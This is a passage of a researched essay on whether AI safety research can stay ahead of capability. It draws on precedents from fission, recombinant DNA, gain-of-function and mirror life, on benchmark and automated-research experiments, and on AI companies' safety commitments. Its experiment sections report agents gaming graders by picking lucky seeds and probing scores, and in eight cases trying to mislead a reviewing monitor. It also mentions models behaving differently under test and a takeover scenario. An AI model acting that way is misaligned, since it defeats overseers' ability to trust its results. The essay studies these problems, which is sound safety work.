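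Secrecy could also alert other countries to the research it was meant to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that fission research had disappeared from foreign journals, and he wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's 1955 estimate that attempts to separate secret science from open science last "perhaps half a decade".

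The secrecy about fission is a weak precedent for putting control before capability. The physicists wanted the dictatorships to learn about the bomb later than the democracies did, not to delay it until somebody had found a way to make it safe. Szilard was meanwhile pressing the American government to support fission research. Secrecy may have affected who got the weapon first, but nobody used the time to develop a safeguard.

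### Recombinant DNA

Molecular biologists paused some of their own research in the 1970s to develop safeguards. They had learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford wanted to combine DNA from a monkey tumour virus with DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a 1971 summer school in Sicily where about eighty people argued until midnight over the hazards of genetic engineering. Part of the worry, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, was that biochemists, who were doing most of these experiments, had less experience of biological hazards than microbiologists.

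*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes a letter that Berg and a group of colleagues published in July 1974, asking for a voluntary halt to two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria types of resistance gene that their species did not already have. The other was joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on. The group advised caution about joining animal DNA to plasmids but didn't ask anyone to stop. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the plasmid technique and had much to gain from going ahead, also signed the letter.

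The letter also called for a conference to decide what should happen next. About 140 people, mostly biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California, after three working groups had assessed the hazards. They agreed that containment should be part of an experiment's design and should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. *CRISPR as agent* calls the four levels of physical containment the conference's most significant result. The participants also wanted researchers to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the work, issued binding rules for its grantees.

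The Asilomar principle is close to Carlsmith's condition that capability must stay inside the safety range. A laboratory could do experiments whose risks its containment could handle, and riskier ones once it built better containment, without anyone first proving that all recombinant DNA was safe. The two years between the letter and the NIH rules went largely into designing the safeguard that the pause was meant to allow time for.

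The restrictions agreed at Asilomar were also fairly modest. Only a few laboratories could do the experiments, and most depended on public money. The halt covered a narrow part of biology and lasted months. When commercial pressure came later, researchers looked for ways around the rules. In 1978 a Harvard group trying to make human insulin in bacteria had to take its experiment to a high-containment laboratory in England. The young company Genentech made the insulin first, using chemically synthesised DNA, which avoided most of the restrictions on human genes.

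The danger turned out to be much smaller than many had feared, and NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that researchers can agree to put a safeguard first, but it is not evidence that the safeguard prevented a disaster.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar, had a worse record. In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note that individual scientists organised the conference, while states organised the treaty. The treaty had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after joining. Weapons scientists had strong reasons to hide their work, whereas molecular biologists wanted to publish their results, so their colleagues could see roughly what they were doing.

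### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and the controversial kind makes viruses more dangerous or more contagious. In 2011 teams in Rotterdam and Wisconsin produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. Supporters said such work could reveal which mutations to watch for in the wild. Critics feared that a laboratory accident could start the pandemic the research was meant to prevent. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary pause that was meant to last sixty days but lasted about a year. Journals published both studies during the pause.

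Accidents in 2014 led to the government's own pause. Federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. On 17 October the White House stopped new funding for experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. It asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. NIH later exempted some of the affected projects, including work on MERS.

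The government spent most of the next three years assessing the risks and benefits. The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific analysed them in a report of about a thousand pages, and a federal advisory board recommended extra review for a small class of especially worrying experiments. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review procedure and NIH lifted the pause.

The new procedure didn't settle the dispute. Asilomar had matched experiments to containment that a laboratory either had or lacked, whereas the 2017 reviewers had to judge whether an experiment's benefits justified its risks. They saw only proposals that somebody had already identified as likely to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, and there were only a handful of these in the early years. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised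 the department for not making clear which research qualified. The procedure also covered only research that the department funded, so it didn't bind private or foreign laboratories with other funding.

The White House issued a broader policy in 2024, to take effect in May 2025. The day before it took effect, a presidential order again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a replacement policy. More than ten years after the first pause, the government was still looking for a lasting rule about which experiments could go ahead. That pause had lasted three years and produced a great deal of analysis, but the two sides of the debate still had no test they both accepted.

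### Mirror life

The warning about mirror life came much earlier in the technology's development. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so such a bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without provoking much of an immune response. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it.

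In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, alongside a technical report of about 300 pages. They argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling new evidence showed that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders should not pay for the attempt. The scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror cells themselves, thought building one was at least ten years away. Their recommendation did not cover individual mirror molecules, which can make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

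At Asilomar, researchers could resume work once they had suitable containment. The mirror-life group reverses the usual burden of proof by asking for positive evidence of safety first. It might never get that evidence, and its members would accept that because they think a whole mirror bacterium would offer little benefit beyond what mirror molecules could provide.

The group's harder problem is technology coupling, the tendency of one technology to bring another forward. Participants at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025 discussed how far towards a mirror cell research should be allowed to go. A mirror ribosome, which would assemble mirror proteins, could make drugs cheaper to produce but would remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. If the rule forbids only the finished bacterium, researchers may complete nearly every step towards it, but extending the rule to the ribosome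 may deprive patients of some useful drugs.

As of 2026, no one has made a mirror bacterium, and no treaty prohibits making one. The restraint depends on scientists and funders, who have so far given up little by holding back. It will be seriously tested if the remaining steps become cheap enough for a laboratory outside the agreement to complete them.

### Safeguards after accidents

Most technologies come into use first and become safe later. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952, and two broke up in flight in early 1954. Investigators put a fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure inside it until the metal tore, which showed that fatigue was the probable cause. The manufacturer had tested for fatigue before the accidents. But it had first put the test section under unusually high pressure, which strengthened the metal around the weak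 points and made the section last far longer than the aircraft did in service.

Air traffic control in the United States followed a similar course. In 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. Two years later, Congress created the agency that became the Federal Aviation Administration. Flying became very safe through many such corrections.

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this method "observe and mitigate" and think it suits most risks from AI as well. Developers can release a system in stages, monitor what happens, collect incident reports and add protections against the problems that actually occur. Shah and colleagues make an exception for severe harms, which they define as harms large enough to damage humanity significantly. They want precautions against these in advance, because the first case could already be a catastrophe.

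This division is sensible, but developers have to decide in advance which risks belong on each side. A small incident can be an early sign of a severe risk, so developers also have to use what they learn from each approach in the other.

Nuclear weapons could cause severe harm from the start, yet many of their safeguards came late. The United States used them in 1945 but began fitting permissive action links, coded locks against unauthorised use, only in the 1960s. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons stationed in Europe. Sandberg says that military resentment delayed the use of such locks for years, and that officers may have deliberately set some codes to all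 zeros.

Other protections took even longer. Bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968. Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion, but the conventional explosives in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium. Explosives that are much less likely to detonate in a crash or fire entered the American arsenal in the 1970s. Sandberg concludes that engineers should build security in from the beginning, because people and organisations get used to working without it.

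The absence of an accidental nuclear explosion does not show that late safeguards are good enough. Even if the chance of a disastrous accident over those decades had been 30%, the most likely result would still have been no such accident. And if an accident had set off a large nuclear war, far fewer people would be alive to study the record.

### What made restraint possible

Asilomar worked best of the four cases and had the most favourable conditions. Few laboratories could do the work, their colleagues could see much of it, and everyone knew what had to happen before it could resume. The fission physicists of 1939 were also few, but Joliot could doubt that the others would hold back, and the plan included no way to decide when publication had become harmless. The gain-of-function pause could be enforced for federally funded research, but it ended in a review procedure that many critics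 didn't trust.

Sandberg looks at a much wider set of restrictions, including many that failed:

| Technology | Restriction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Strong encryption | US export controls in the 1990s | Code spread abroad anyway |
| Embryonic stem cells | Limits on US federal funding from 1996 | Private and state money kept research going |
| Recreational drugs | Bans in most of the world | Use stayed widespread, while scientific research fell sharply |
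| Human reproductive cloning | Bans in most countries | Largely held, with very little demand |
| Blinding laser weapons | Treaty agreed in 1995 | Largely held, though weapons that dazzle people remain |
| Nuclear weapons | Control of materials, and political pressure | Slower spread |

He concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce. They tend to fail under the opposite conditions, such as when small groups can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight. None of the bans he considers was fully effective.

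AI has features from both lists. Training the most advanced systems takes enormous data centres and specialised chips, which a government can find and restrict much as it can uranium enrichment plants. But a finished model is a file that people can copy, like the encryption software that spread despite export controls. There are only a few leading developers, but they compete with each other and answer to rival governments. Outsiders can see a data centre without knowing what its computers are doing, which is a central problem in designing a treaty.

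Demand is the larger difference. The Asilomar pause stopped a few experiments while the rest of biology continued, and hardly anybody wants to clone people. AI is useful in nearly every industry as well as in war, so holding it back means giving up far more. But Sandberg observes that bans curb research and commercial development more readily than illegal use. A large company needs investors, customers and a public address, so it cannot easily ignore the law.

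AI researchers also lack an agreed test for resuming. Biologists could borrow much of their containment from people who already handled dangerous microbes, and they could check an airlock or a filter without releasing anything. AI developers have no comparable way to check whether a system has the right motives, and the system may behave differently when it recognises a test. However, AI systems, unlike mirror bacteria, can help with the research that would make their successors safe.

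These examples cannot show how often restraint succeeds. People remember Asilomar partly because it was unusual, and scientists who quietly dropped a dangerous idea seldom left a record. Some apparent successes also involve technologies that few people wanted, such as cloning, which might have stayed rare without any ban. A fair estimate would include every technology that informed people once thought dangerous, even those that nobody tried to restrain, and compare technologies that were in similar demand.

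The four cases are least informative about long pauses. Recombinant DNA had large commercial value, but researchers paused work on it for months and had a safeguard within two years. The mirror-life group is prepared to hold off indefinitely on developing a technology with little commercial value. In none of the four cases did competitors wait many years for something they badly wanted while others worked on making it safe.

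## Measurements and experiments: can safety research get ahead of capability research?

Extra time before advanced AI is only worth having if people can use it to make AI safer. The biologists who paused in 1974 could design better containment before doing risky experiments, and containment did not make the experiments more powerful. AI safety researchers may have neither advantage, because some of their work may need systems that nobody has built yet, and some of it also makes AI systems more capable.

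### Which safety scores rise with capability?

Researchers compare AI models on standard tests called benchmarks, and by 2024 they had benchmarks for honesty, fairness, resistance to misuse and many other kinds of safety. People could give reasons to think that nearly every one measured something other than general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked such reasoning against data.

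They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score. They collected the models' results on twelve tests of general ability, including mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled the tests to have the same average and spread. A standard technique called principal component analysis then finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. If B is the table of rescaled results and w the list of weights, the capability score of model i is

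(B · w)ᵢ.

This one number accounts for about 71% of the variation in the models' results.

They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. If the five models that came 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability came 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety, the correlation would be 0.8. Ordinary capability tests correlate with each other at about 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capability that strongly is hardly a separate measurement. Ren and colleagues call anything below 0.4 low.

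| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
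| Human jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests that people have disguised | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined tracked capability closely. A company can raise its scores on these just by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing.

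If a benchmark measures a real safety property and its scores correlate highly with capability, the property will probably improve as models do, and safety researchers can work on something else. Order matters more for properties that stay the same or get worse. The more capable models were more sycophantic, and they also had more dangerous knowledge, which is nearly unavoidable in a model that knows more biology.

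The choice of measure can decide the result. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, for example if it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure, averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence scores 0.09, while one that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% scores 0.24, although both are perfectly calibrated. After Ren and colleagues reversed the scale so that higher meant better, Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 0.96. A measure that leaves out the accuracy component correlated with accuracy at only 0.20.

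However, correlations across models can't establish causation. The companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training, so scores on a safety benchmark could rise with capability because of that training. The relationship can also change over time. One test using misleading images probably measured something distinct from ordinary accuracy in early vision models, but later scores followed accuracy almost perfectly. Ren and colleagues also left out areas without established benchmarks, including some of those closest to the control problem, such as understanding a model's internal workings and finding hidden behaviours. Their "half" therefore describes popular benchmarks in 2024, not safety research as a whole.

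More direct evidence comes from a 2026 experiment that changed individual models. Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for ways to train small open models out of ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with jailbreaks. They rejected any method that significantly lowered a model's score on one of three capability tests. For all ten faults, the leading method improved the model's score on a safety benchmark the agents had never seen.

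Capability mostly held up. General knowledge scores stayed the same or rose in eight of the ten cases, and mathematics scores did so in seven. But instruction-following scores fell in all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The rule reliably detected only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, so it could exclude a large loss but not a moderate one.

These faults can therefore be reduced without making a model more capable, as sequencing requires. But a company in a race has a reason to skip a method that makes its product slightly worse.

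### A safety method that sold

Training from human feedback had the opposite effect on the product. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers then train the AI system to give answers that the second model rates highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017. It gave developers a way to convey goals that nobody knows how to write down, and conveying such goals is part of the control problem.

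It also made AI much more useful. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model a hundred times larger. OpenAI used the same method to train ChatGPT, which it released later that year.

Ren and colleagues describe the argument that this was bound to happen. People prefer competent answers, so training a model on their preferences also rewards competence. The two benchmarks of human preference in their study correlated with capability at 0.79 and 0.62. Some of the best base models, which have not had chat training, did better on MT-Bench than many chat models.

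Training on human feedback helped with safety by teaching models to refuse some harmful requests and to do more of what users meant. But it also gave companies a product that brought in money for larger models. When a safety method speeds up capabilities in this way, that can cancel its effect on whether safety arrives before capability.

When a safety method has commercial value, companies adopt it without a law or a treaty, but that value can also speed up the capability the method was supposed to stay ahead of. Nobody knows how much of the benefit this speedup cancelled in the case of the method used to make models follow instructions. Developers would probably have found another way to do that, since training on example conversations already partly works.

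### How many people work on safety?

By a rough count, about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. OpenAI alone grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, although many of them don't do research. The number of technical safety researchers has grown by about 21% a year, while a loose guess for capability researchers is 30% to 40%. If the number of capability researchers grew by 35% a year, their ratio to technical safety researchers would double about every six years.

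These figures depend on what people call safety research. Ren and colleagues point out that work from a safety team tends to count as safety research by default, and that grant applicants have an incentive to describe capability work as safety work. If half of the 600 were working on problems that larger models will solve anyway, only 300 would be doing much to change the order of arrival.

Safety research is a small enough field for money to make a difference. Yueh-Han and colleagues paid experienced safety researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, another 600 full-time researchers would cost about $180 million a year, not counting computing power. Finding that many good people would be harder than paying them. Headcounts also become less informative as AI systems do more of both safety and capability research.

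### What would anyone do with the extra time?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks a pause in 2023 would have made "little sense" because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were capable of little deception, cheating or hacking. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do all of these things, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. He now believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

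Amodei in effect argues that a pause in 2023 would have delayed safety research almost as much as capability research, while a pause now would not. Bostrom prefers a late pause for a similar reason.

A pause in 2023 would have stopped Amodei's company, among others, so his account of what a pause could have achieved needs checking. The 2026 experiment on ten faults provides a partial check, because its AI agents relied heavily on older research. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods they proposed followed a technique published in 2023. For power-seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, mostly in a form that also dates from 2023. Several of the benchmarks were from that year or earlier. Without their survey of earlier research, the agents achieved 21% of the possible improvement on sycophancy, down from 29%, though the experimenters tried this only once.

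The agents also trained models of two to seven billion parameters, some much weaker than the best model of 2023. The methods they found still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. So researchers can learn something useful about misbehaviour from weak models, at least when the misbehaviour is simple.

This doesn't show that a pause would have been a good idea, because researchers did all of this work without one. A pause would have given them more time with the same models, but they still couldn't have studied the later problems Amodei describes, such as groups of agents working together to cheat. Even so, the bacteria comparison is too strong.

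On Amodei's account, the same abilities make a model both worth studying and dangerous. He fears that within six to twelve months a misaligned swarm of agents could be able to take over the entire internet. If models become informative only shortly before they become that dangerous, researchers will have little time to learn from them, and they will use that time better if they have already prepared their methods, tests and staff. Somebody could also use Amodei's reasoning in 2028 to say that the models of 2026 had been too primitive to be worth a pause.

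Some preparation doesn't need advanced models. Amodei himself wants more time for the public to decide how society should use AI, and people could have started on that in 2023. Governments could also have built up expertise and worked out how to verify an agreement, though they might not have done so while the danger still seemed remote.

The case for early theory is harder to assess. The cryptographers who prepared for quantum computers had no large one to experiment on, but they could describe exactly what it would do. Nobody has a comparably exact description of how an advanced AI system would go wrong. Ren and colleagues call alignment theory counterproductive as a guide to machine learning research, because plausible verbal arguments were so bad at predicting which benchmarks would track capability. They still think speculation can help people identify possible failures. This more modest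 role for theory can matter a good deal if researchers then find a way to test for those failures on existing systems.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

In 2023, OpenAI researchers ran an experiment on an old theoretical worry. People will eventually have to supervise systems more capable than they are, and they can't yet test whether that will work. The researchers used a weak AI model in place of the human supervisor and trained a stronger model on the weak model's answers, mistakes included, to see whether the stronger model would copy the weak one or do better. When GPT-4 was trained this way on answers from a model at about the level of GPT-2, which dates from 2019, it could come close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks.

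Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered,

(s − w) / (c − w),

where w is the weak teacher's score, s is the student's score, and c is the score the student gets after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60% and correct answers would bring the student to 80%, a student that scores 65% has recovered 0.25 of the gap.

In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine AI agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The agents were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace. They proposed ideas, ran experiments, and shared their findings and code. Their task was to teach a model with four billion parameters to predict which of two chat responses people would prefer, using a model with half a billion parameters as the teacher.

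Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best one recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000. The agents did better when the researchers gave each one a different broad direction to start from, because otherwise most soon converged on a few similar ideas.

One of their methods, which recovered 0.78 of the gap, starts with the untrained strong model's own prediction for each pair of answers. It then estimates how often the weak teacher is wrong on different kinds of example, and gives more weight to the strong model's prediction where the teacher looks unreliable. The strong model trains on the combined labels, and the method then repeats these steps with the improved model.

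The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks, because the people were tuning old methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit unlimited answers for scoring, and they used this to cheat. Some trained many versions of a model with different random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. Others changed one answer at a time and used the score to find the correct one. On a coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether the code worked, which made both the teacher and the student unnecessary. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and patching them led the agents to find new ones.

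Tests on new material gave mixed results. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding problems. The best method worked on both, while the other worked only on mathematics. They then used Anthropic's production system to try the method that re-weights the teacher's labels, this time with a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. The method gained half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues suspect they didn't draw out the large model's opinions well enough, but the result supports Amodei's worry about learning from small models.

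### AI agents on ten faults

The later experiment by Yueh-Han and colleagues made cheating harder. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent had to write up its method before seeing any results. A monitor compared the write-up with the code, and a separate program then scored the trained model without showing the agent any test questions. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of their improvements on several benchmarks, so they couldn't succeed by improving on only the easiest ones. A method that closed 40% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would get zero.

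The experimenters also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and together covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help. An agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the computers that trained the models.

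But the humans were at a serious disadvantage because they couldn't see their results and try again. The agents' best method for each fault was also chosen from roughly 150, and because the scores were noisy, the top score was probably partly luck. Yueh-Han and colleagues therefore see a division of labour rather than a direct contest. People would choose what to measure, agents would search for methods, and people would refine the most promising ones.

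The monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these the agent reran an existing method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about what its method did. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts. Still, these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and a system with hidden goals might.

Another test came closer to what developers will need, which is for trusted systems to make stronger successors safe. The experimenters asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its safety training. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set contained only about 2,400 examples and brought the early version to 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version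 Anthropic released.

This is encouraging, but Sonnet 5 was aiming for a good result on that same kind of audit. The experimenters didn't check whether the improvement would survive extended training on other tasks. The gap in ability between the two models was also small, while people supervising a superintelligence would face an enormous one.

Both experiments also needed a score that showed whether a method worked, and the hardest safety problems don't have one. Researchers can count how often a model agrees with a false statement, but they can't yet count how often it conceals information it has, because they would need to know what it was concealing. On problems like that, people checking the work of an AI that does research could miss its mistakes.

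More proposals can even make passing a flawed test weaker evidence that a method works. In the earlier example of imperfect tests, a control method that passed had a 36% chance of working. If agents produced ten times as many proposals without finding any more good ones, that chance would fall to about 5%. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good measures of success.

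### How much faster is capability research?

Capability research already has many such measures, and AI is speeding it up. The most detailed evidence is METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time evaluators spent eleven weeks at the company and interviewed about fifteen of its staff.

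They used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that other developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

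Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation. METR also found no shortage of data or computing power holding progress back. AI could not yet make major contributions to the core parts of model training fully on its own, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

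Outsiders could easily have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that it is much clearer once the data include models that Anthropic has not released. METR also thought that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought these models might already have crossed its early warning threshold. Keeping capability within the safety range requires knowing how capable current models are, and if METR is right, even Anthropic's official account lagged behind its models.

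Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons. (Cotra works at METR but was writing independently, without having seen the redacted evidence.) Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. Let c be the share that normally comes from compute. If the growth of compute doesn't change, algorithms have to improve x times as fast to double the total, where

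c + (1 − c)x = 2.

x is 2.5 when c is a third and 3 when c is a half. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments are equally important, the pace of discovery rises only with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that researchers initially had to work four to nine times as fast. The figure may now be about ten, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve.

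The square-root rule is a simplifying assumption, and people tend to be poor judges of their own productivity. But even a much smaller speed-up would be large compared with what ordinary research tools provide.

None of this measures safety research. METR's index consists of well-specified tasks, and Lorica points out that it's unclear how far the results apply to more complicated work. In the earlier example with random arrival times, if the capability rate doubled and the safety rate stayed the same, the chance that safety comes first would fall from 33% to 20%. The safety rate would also have to double to restore the original odds.

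### The advantage of easy checking

Safety researchers can use the same AI tools as capability researchers to write code and run experiments, and in one respect automation helps safety research more. Good human safety researchers are scarce, but a company can put more AI agents to work on safety just by adding computing power, and it could reassign agents from capability research in an afternoon.

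What the agents can accomplish depends on how easily people can check their results. A capability researcher can usually see within hours whether a change raised a model's score in mathematics or programming. Some safety failures appear only after a model has worked independently for days, or so rarely that researchers need many long runs to observe them. Others have no benchmark because nobody has seen them yet. Yueh-Han and colleagues expect alignment research to continue improving, but perhaps more slowly than capability research, where feedback is easier to get.

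The difference could be large even if both fields have equally good tools. Suppose AI does its share of any research ten times as fast as people, and the rest continues at its old speed. If AI can take over nine-tenths of capability research, that research becomes 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/10), or about 5.3, times as fast. If it can take over only half of safety research, that research becomes 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8, times as fast. The chance that safety comes first then falls from 33% to 15%.

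Delaying capability becomes more valuable in this situation. Before automation, a five-year delay raised the chance by 15 percentage points, from 33% to 48%. With automation, the same delay raises it by 31 points, from 15% to 46%, because safety researchers get nearly twice as much done in those years. The larger gain depends on developers using their best systems for safety work throughout the delay, and on people being able to tell which results are good.

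## What AI developers have promised and done

For now, the people who run the leading AI companies make most of the decisions about whether to delay capability for safety. Their conduct since 2023 is the most direct evidence of whether a safety condition can delay capability in practice. Four facts help in judging each case: whether the company stated a condition in advance, who decided whether it was met, what the company had to give up to keep its promise, and whether it did delay capability.

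### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team had four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling a superintelligence, which OpenAI thought could arrive within the decade. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and run it on a very large scale. This plan is close to the intermediate goal that interests Carlsmith. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team ran the original experiment with a weak teacher and a strong student.

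Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, the same week OpenAI launched GPT-4o. The company dissolved the team with more than three years left. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that the team never received its 20%. OpenAI said it would spread the team's work across its other research groups.

The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and none that it secured later. If a company's computing power triples every year, that fixed amount falls from 20% of the total to about 2% after two years.

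OpenAI also never promised to hold a model back if the team fell behind, so the end of the team did not delay any model. Speeding up safety work can change the order of arrival without any restraint on capability, but only if the company keeps paying for that work.

### Policies with an exit

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 made further training conditional on safeguards. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model reached a level before that level's safeguards were ready, which applied the Asilomar principle to AI. It would test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and it set the warning threshold low enough that a model should not become dangerous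 between tests.

Anthropic judged its own compliance with its policy. The main test came in May 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would seriously help somebody make a weapon of mass destruction. It put the third level of safeguards in place before releasing the model. But about a week before the release, it had narrowed the security standard for that level, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. No pause under the policy ever became public, which could mean that safety kept up with capability or that the company adjusted the rule when it came close to having to pause.

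In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop development on its own whenever its safeguards fell short. The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals, and a risk report every three to six months. It explained that tests for dangerous abilities were seldom conclusive, that governments had not followed with laws, and that no company could meet some of the higher security standards alone. It also argued that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

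The new condition is much harder to meet. When several companies are within a few months of each other, each can sincerely believe that another is leading, so none of them has to wait.

Other companies had already made their safeguards depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, lets the company lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind gave itself more discretion in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which says that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

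The usual argument for such clauses is that a second careless developer adds little risk once there is a first. This is reasonable for some kinds of misuse, since if a rival's model already explains how to make a weapon, another model with the same information doesn't change much. But it is a bad argument about loss of control, because each poorly controlled system is a separate chance of disaster. If a rival's system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a second company's system has an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one disaster is 19%.

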